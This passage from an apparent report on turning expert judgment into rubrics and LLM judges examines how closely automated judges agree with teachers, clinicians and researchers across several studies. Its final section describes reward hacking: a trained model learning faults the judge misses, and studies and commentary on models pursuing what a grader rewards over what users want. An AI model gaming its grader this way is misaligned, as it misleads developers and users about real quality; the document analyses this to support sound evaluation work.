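| Clinician 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The summary passes if the developer goes by the majority on each criterion, since it meets both, but fails if the developer goes by the majority of the clinicians' final verdicts. The choice between these rules can matter as much as the wording of a criterion.

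Averaging uses everyone's score but can hide disagreement. If five teachers give a hint 5 and five give it 1, the mean is 3, the same as for a hint that all ten consider mediocre. The developer should probably improve the mediocre hint, but for the other it would be better to find out what the teachers disagree about.

Averaging works well when raters share a standard and make unrelated mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It also makes scores more stable. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the intraclass correlation across all the ratings was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. But when Expert A gives a 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives a 2, the average of 3 matches neither standard, even if it is stable. *What Users Cannot See* warns that an automated judge may agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with each other, without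 being a better judge than they are.

The last option is to report each group's score separately, for example 4.6 from teachers of beginners and 1.8 from teachers of advanced classes. This is the most informative option if the groups differ, but someone has to identify them. Sorting HealthBench's physicians by specialty would have helped little, and the psychiatrists' philosophies became clear only in interviews. Reporting groups separately also requires more raters than most projects have. In the HealthBench data, 94% of cases had exactly two raters, so a disagreement was usually one rater against another.

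The case for consensus is mainly practical. Some decisions need a single answer, such as whether a school uses a tutoring program or whether a chatbot reminds users that it is an AI. A fixed standard also keeps results comparable and makes it harder to pick whichever expert likes the product. Some disagreement isn't worth preserving because it comes from misreading a criterion or not paying attention.

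One reason to keep dissent is that experts may be right about different people. A teacher whose students give up easily may rightly want a fuller hint than a teacher whose students enjoy being stuck. Of the items IMPACT kept, those on timing, patient-centered care and the appropriate setting had the least support, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that these depend on the health system and culture. An intensive care unit with few monitors may need different advice from one with many. If experts disagree because they work with different people or in different settings, a conditional criterion such as "gives only the next step, unless the student has already tried it and failed" will serve both sides better than a compromise.

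If the developer cannot find such a condition, they can still choose a rule and record the objection. Some medical panels already publish what they could not settle. *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice guidelines* plans to list unresolved items under "Areas of Debate", and *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* reports them as areas of divergence. A rubric for tutoring hints could do the same, so a school that disagreed with the developer's choice would know which criterion to change.

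## Whether an automated evaluator applies the criteria as their authors would

Once teachers have settled on a rubric, an LLM judge usually does the marking from the written version. Its verdicts can differ from the teachers' because the wording leaves out part of what they meant, or because the model misapplies the wording.

### From interviews to a scoring prompt

Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri (2025) describe in *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment* how they used experts' opinions to build an automated judge at Amazon for a program that writes workplace training material. They began by interviewing learning designers and collecting comments that designers had already made on AI-written material. In the most useful comments, designers pointed to a particular passage, explained what was wrong with it and offered a rewrite. The team then ranked the qualities that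 experts raised by importance and by how measurable they seemed. Ranking by measurability is practical, but it could exclude a very important quality that is hard to measure.

Next, a language model wrote a scoring guide for each quality, drafting in separate steps a definition based on what a reader could observe, a scale, sample passages to anchor its levels, and standards for checking whether the guide worked. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, received the definition, the scale and a piece of training material, and returned a score from 1 to 5 with a justification. To make the scores steadier, the framework averages several runs and puts reference examples in the prompt.

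In the last stage, *calibration*, experts score a set of samples without seeing the judge's scores. The team looks for patterns in the disagreements and asks the experts for their reasons. It then revises the definition, scale, examples or prompt and measures agreement again, repeating the process until agreement reaches a threshold. That threshold should be higher when the experts agree closely with one another.

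The meaning of a criterion can shift while the model drafts the scoring guide. One of the designers' requirements was that content should clearly support the learning objectives. The finished guide checks whether the material requires the kind of thinking specified in the objective. If learners are supposed to analyze trade-offs but the quiz only asks them to remember facts, the material scores badly. A judge can apply this check much more easily than "clearly support", but it covers only the level of thinking, so a quiz that required careful analysis of the wrong topic could score well.

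Choma and colleagues tested the judge on 13 pieces of content with 60 expert ratings. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.31, or 0.37 by rank, and were slightly higher on average. One version of the intraclass correlation reached 0.94, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the others, and the paper does not specify which version or which qualities it covered.

All these results predate calibration. Choma and colleagues expect agreement to improve with further rounds, but they report no figures from after a revision. They also do not report how closely the experts agreed with one another, although they say the threshold depends on it. The paper therefore clearly describes how to build and calibrate a judge, but provides very little evidence that calibration works.

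### One criterion and 100 hints

An invented example shows what calibration has to catch. A teacher reads the full solution to 3x + 5 = 20 and complains, "It gives the game away." A language model turns this into the criterion "reveals no step beyond the next one." It adds "Subtract 5 from both sides" as an example that passes and the full solution as one that fails. A panel of teachers then marks 100 new hints for whether they give the game away, and the judge marks the same hints against the criterion:

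| | Judge fails the hint | Judge passes the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers fail the hint | 8 | 12 |
| Teachers pass the hint | 2 | 78 |

The judge and the teachers agree on 86 of the 100 hints. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. A developer's report of 86% agreement could sound convincing, although a judge that passed every hint would have reached 80%. Kappa is a better warning, but it does not show that the judge passed 12 of the 20 bad hints, which is what a school most needs to know.

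The developer should then read those 12 hints. Suppose in some of them the student had already reached 3x = 15, and the hint was "Divide both sides by 3 to get x = 5." This reveals no step beyond the next one, because there are no more steps. The judge applied the criterion correctly, but the criterion does not cover the teacher's complaint. Adding "and does not state the final answer" would fix it. Another of the 12 might solve 3x + 5 = 26 from start to finish and tell the student to do the same. In that case the criterion is worded adequately but the judge has misapplied it, so adding an example to the prompt may help more than redefining the criterion.

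After these changes, the developer needs to test the judge on new hints. The new wording and examples came from the judge's mistakes on the first 100 hints, so a second test on those hints would overstate its accuracy. If the revised judge catches 18 of the 20 bad hints in the old set but only 13 of 20 in a new one, 13 is the better guide to how it will do on future hints. Even that is a rough estimate, because 20 bad hints is a small sample. For example, a judge that catches 8 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 22% to 61%, so a developer who cares about a rare fault should collect more examples of it.

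Errors also need to be reported separately for each criterion. If the rubric has nine other criteria and the judge agrees with the teachers on 97% of verdicts for each, its average agreement across all ten is about 96%, which hides the problem with this one.

Finally, the developer needs to know how well people do. Suppose a teacher from outside the panel marks the same 100 hints:

| Compared with the panel | Judge | Outside teacher |
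|---|---|---|
| Bad hints caught, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Good hints wrongly failed, out of 80 | 2 | 6 |
| Agreement | 86% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The judge looks almost as good as the outside teacher on raw agreement, but it misses 12 of the 20 bad hints, while the teacher misses six. Since the teacher also misses some, it isn't reasonable to expect the judge to catch all 20.

### GPT-4 against dietitians and psychologists

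*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group received 25 questions from its own field, with two AI-written answers to each. The experts chose the better answer overall, then answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was clearer. GPT-4 did the same, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an *expert persona*, an instruction to act as a dietitian or psychologist. The table shows how often its choices matched the experts'.

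| Question | Dietetics: ordinary prompt | Dietetics: expert persona | Mental health: ordinary prompt | Mental health: expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational value | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalization | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

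Guessing would give about 50% agreement. The experts agreed with one another on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, more often than GPT-4 agreed with them in either field. The persona raised overall agreement by 4 percentage points. Its effect on the narrower questions was mixed, but each of those rows is based on only about ten comparisons per field, so the drop from 70% to 40% on clarity may come from three comparisons.

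The written explanations show that GPT-4 and the experts understood clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to call an answer clearer when it was more detailed, while the experts wanted something a client could take in. One psychologist preferred a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 also overlooked some advice that the experts considered dangerous. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told people what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

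Szymanski and colleagues then put the overall question to ten non-expert crowdworkers for each field. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time, more often than with either group of professionals, and the expert persona lowered this to 76%. GPT-4 may have agreed more with lay people because companies train models largely on their preferences, but the study did not test this. Either way, a developer who consulted dietitians could still have ended up with a judge whose preferences were closer to the general public's.

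### Clinicians and judges in Rwanda

GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer judges have had similar difficulties. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 clinical questions of the kind Rwandan community health workers ask. Each question had up to six answers, one from a local clinician and the others from language models, for about 3,000 answers in all.

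Six doctors from a district hospital scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including logical reasoning, omission of important information and understanding of the local context. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed any criterion where their scores differed by more than a point. Five LLM judges received the same rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favor long answers.

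Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the doctors on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. In the table, the effect of length is the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer.

| Evaluator | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Scores compared with doctors' | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
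| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close overall | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Higher | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Lower | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much higher | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Higher | 1.98 |
| Doctors | – | – | 1.20 |

Three of the five judges favored long answers far more than the doctors did, despite the instruction. All except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content. They were not too lenient about missing information, so a single "completeness" criterion would have hidden the weakness.

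Combining the judges helped a little. A weighted average of three of them matched the doctors on five criteria. But Williams and colleagues fitted the weights to the same doctors' scores they used to test the average, so it might do worse on new answers. A plain average of all five judges matched the doctors on only one criterion.

The most serious failure concerned demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment by age, sex, ethnicity or wealth. Nearly every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the doctors found possible bias in some of them. No judge or combination of judges matched the doctors on this criterion. A developer using one of these judges to monitor a health service would have seen little or no sign of bias. The doctors may have been wrong about particular answers, but scores that are nearly all perfect can't separate biased answers from unbiased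 ones.

Matching an average is also a fairly easy test, because a judge that scored half the answers a point too high and the other half a point too low would pass it. Agreement on individual scores was much weaker. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, average agreement was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.22 between a judge and a doctor. When a judge scored the same answers again, it agreed with itself at 0.90. This consistency is useful for comparing two programs, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

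Cost is the strongest argument for the automated judges. The most expensive one cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for the doctors. Williams and colleagues think this difference could justify using a panel of judges to screen out plainly unsuitable models, but not to replace the doctors.

The study may understate what a judge can do. The models date from 2025, and the prompt included no Rwandan guidelines or information about local diseases, which the doctors already knew. The doctors also tended to give higher scores to answers written by clinicians. This could be favoritism, or those answers may have suited Rwandan practice better. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that when a judge disagrees with the doctors, the judge might sometimes be right.

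### Judges in other languages

The model judges in the Rwanda study also scored answers in Kinyarwanda. MedGemma's average scores were 0.24 points further from the doctors' than in English, and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, while GPT-OSS's were closer. A judge's results in English are therefore a poor guide to its results in another language.

In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in several languages, experts and an LLM judge scored 45 answers in each of Thai, Chinese and Japanese. The *concordance coefficient*, which falls when two raters differ in the order or level of their scores, was 0.77 for Thai, 0.56 for Chinese and 0.11 for Japanese. The judge's score was within a point of the experts' on 96% of the Thai answers and 64% of the Japanese ones. Testing only in Thai might have led a developer to think the judge was ready for use. Part of the gap could come from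 the experts, since a different group may have set a different standard in each language.

The direction of the error also varies. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) examined health chatbots in Indian languages and found that LLM judges were more lenient than people and gave a much narrower range of scores. Two judges correlated with each other at about 0.40 but with people at only about 0.13. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), on language tutoring in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 was harsher than native speakers. The gap was largest for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy and smaller for how natural the text sounded. Subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's score would improve the results in the first project but worsen them in the second.

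### Research proposals

Even experts find criteria such as "promising" and "feasible" hard to apply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

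At first, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues in the other pair 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68%, counting only preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Some of the original disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some came from misreading a proposal.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With so few pairs, each of these results could be off by roughly 10 points. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test. Two other new models scored near chance, so a newer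 model is not automatically a better judge.

Some of the failures occurred because the models didn't follow the rubric. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Yet for pairs written in response to the same question, the models' explanations relied on this 42% of the time. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that came from the same question right.

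Removing the question from the prompt worked better than telling the models to disregard it, and improved their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. That is only about three pairs, but other developers could easily try the same change. For example, if a teacher does not want a judge to consider the length of a student's conversation, the developer can leave the conversation out.

Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences was less reliable. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. Baig and colleagues found shortcuts in the models' explanations, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher usually liked. Anchor examples in a rubric carry the same risk. A judge shown three bad hints containing the word "then" may start to fail hints for that word.

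Two other studies of research proposals are more favorable to LLM judges. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers, 14 LLM judges matched the experts' overall preferences between 60% and 73% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores of the three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. *IdeaScientist* concludes that the judges are a reasonable substitute.

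This comparison slightly favors the judges, because the average of two people's scores is easier to correlate with than one person's. If the two experts' scores were equally spread out, the judges' correlation with a single expert would be about 0.45 to 0.52, only a little below the 0.56 between the experts. That may be good enough for a first sort of several hundred proposals.

These studies measure whether a judge applies the experts' standard, which may itself be poor. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the studies don't show which ones would have led to good research.

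### Where judges and experts agree

Some automated judges match experts closely. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a judge for an AI system that answers patients' questions around the time of surgery. The judge sorted real conversations into the same four categories that physicians used, and agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). Agreement was high in all four categories, so the overall figure does not mask poor agreement in a small category. The paper also cites a judge of clinical summaries whose scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human evaluators.

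The surgical judge only had to choose among four defined categories, while the judges in Rwanda had to decide whether an answer's reasoning deserved a 3 or a 4. Williams and colleagues found much less agreement than HealthBench's developers reported, and they suggest that the form of the rubric also explains this difference, since HealthBench used specific yes-or-no criteria. An LLM judge and a doctor are more likely to agree on whether an answer gives a dose than on how well it reflects medical consensus.

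Judges also do better when given the relevant evidence. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a maternal health assistant, first had a judge assess answers from its own knowledge, and the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. The paper calls it critical to give the judge the passages the assistant had retrieved and ask whether they supported each claim. The high agreement on PhysAssistBench has a similar explanation, since many of its criteria concern facts in a patient's record. In the tutoring example, a developer could give the judge a list of the remaining solution steps, so that it only has to check whether the hint mentions any step after the first.

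Automated judges can misapply criteria even when the categories are fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes judges that checked diagnosis codes, which come from a closed list. They confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones, misunderstood terms in the prompt, and overstated the performance of the systems under test. The review concludes that judges do not reliably apply a rubric as a set of rules, and instead imitate what scoring looks like. The errors fit that explanation, but some could equally come from a lack of clinical knowledge, which better evidence in the prompt might correct.

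Agreement can also be high because a narrow criterion leaves out what the expert cared about. The judge and the teachers might agree for 99% of hints on whether a step beyond the next one appears, while hints that reveal the final answer still pass. So the developer should sometimes ask teachers to mark hints against their original complaint, "it gives the game away," and compare those marks with the judge's.

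### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can use an automated judge's scores to improve the program that writes the outputs. Choma and colleagues plan to do this by automatically rewriting the prompt of Amazon's content generator until its material scores well. They expect a comprehensive set of metrics to prevent overfitting, in which the material scores well without being better. But a judge that applies some metrics badly could still allow overfitting, even if the metrics cover everything the experts care about.

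Training a model on rubric scores, so that high-scoring replies become more likely, works on the same principle but changes the model more deeply. The reported gains can be large. In the *InfiMed-ORBIT* project, a small medical model's score on the hardest HealthBench conversations almost quadrupled.

Training also exploits the judge's mistakes. In the tutoring example, the judge catches 8 of the 20 bad hints. Training on its verdicts would make those 8 rarer, which is an improvement, but it would not discourage the 12 that the judge misses, because they earn the same reward as good hints. If the model ends up writing only the kinds of bad hint that the judge misses, its record could look nearly perfect by the judge's verdicts while 12 in every 100 hints give away the answer.

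Training could make this problem worse. Suppose another criterion rewards hints that lead the student to the right answer on the next attempt. A hint that states the final answer would then score higher than a good hint whenever the judge fails to detect it, and the program would learn to write more hints like it. The agreement rate the developer measured before training would no longer apply, because the program would be writing different hints.

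Models can also learn more generally to do what a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. The researchers created this conflict themselves, so the experiment does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

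In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the released model GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one writer's impression rather than a measurement, and it does not establish that rubric rewards cause this behavior.

A developer who trains on a rubric therefore needs a check that isn't used in training. The most direct one is to have teachers mark a fresh sample of the trained program's hints without seeing the judge's scores. The sample should include plenty of hints that received full marks, because if the program has learned to produce faults that the judge misses, they will be in those hints.
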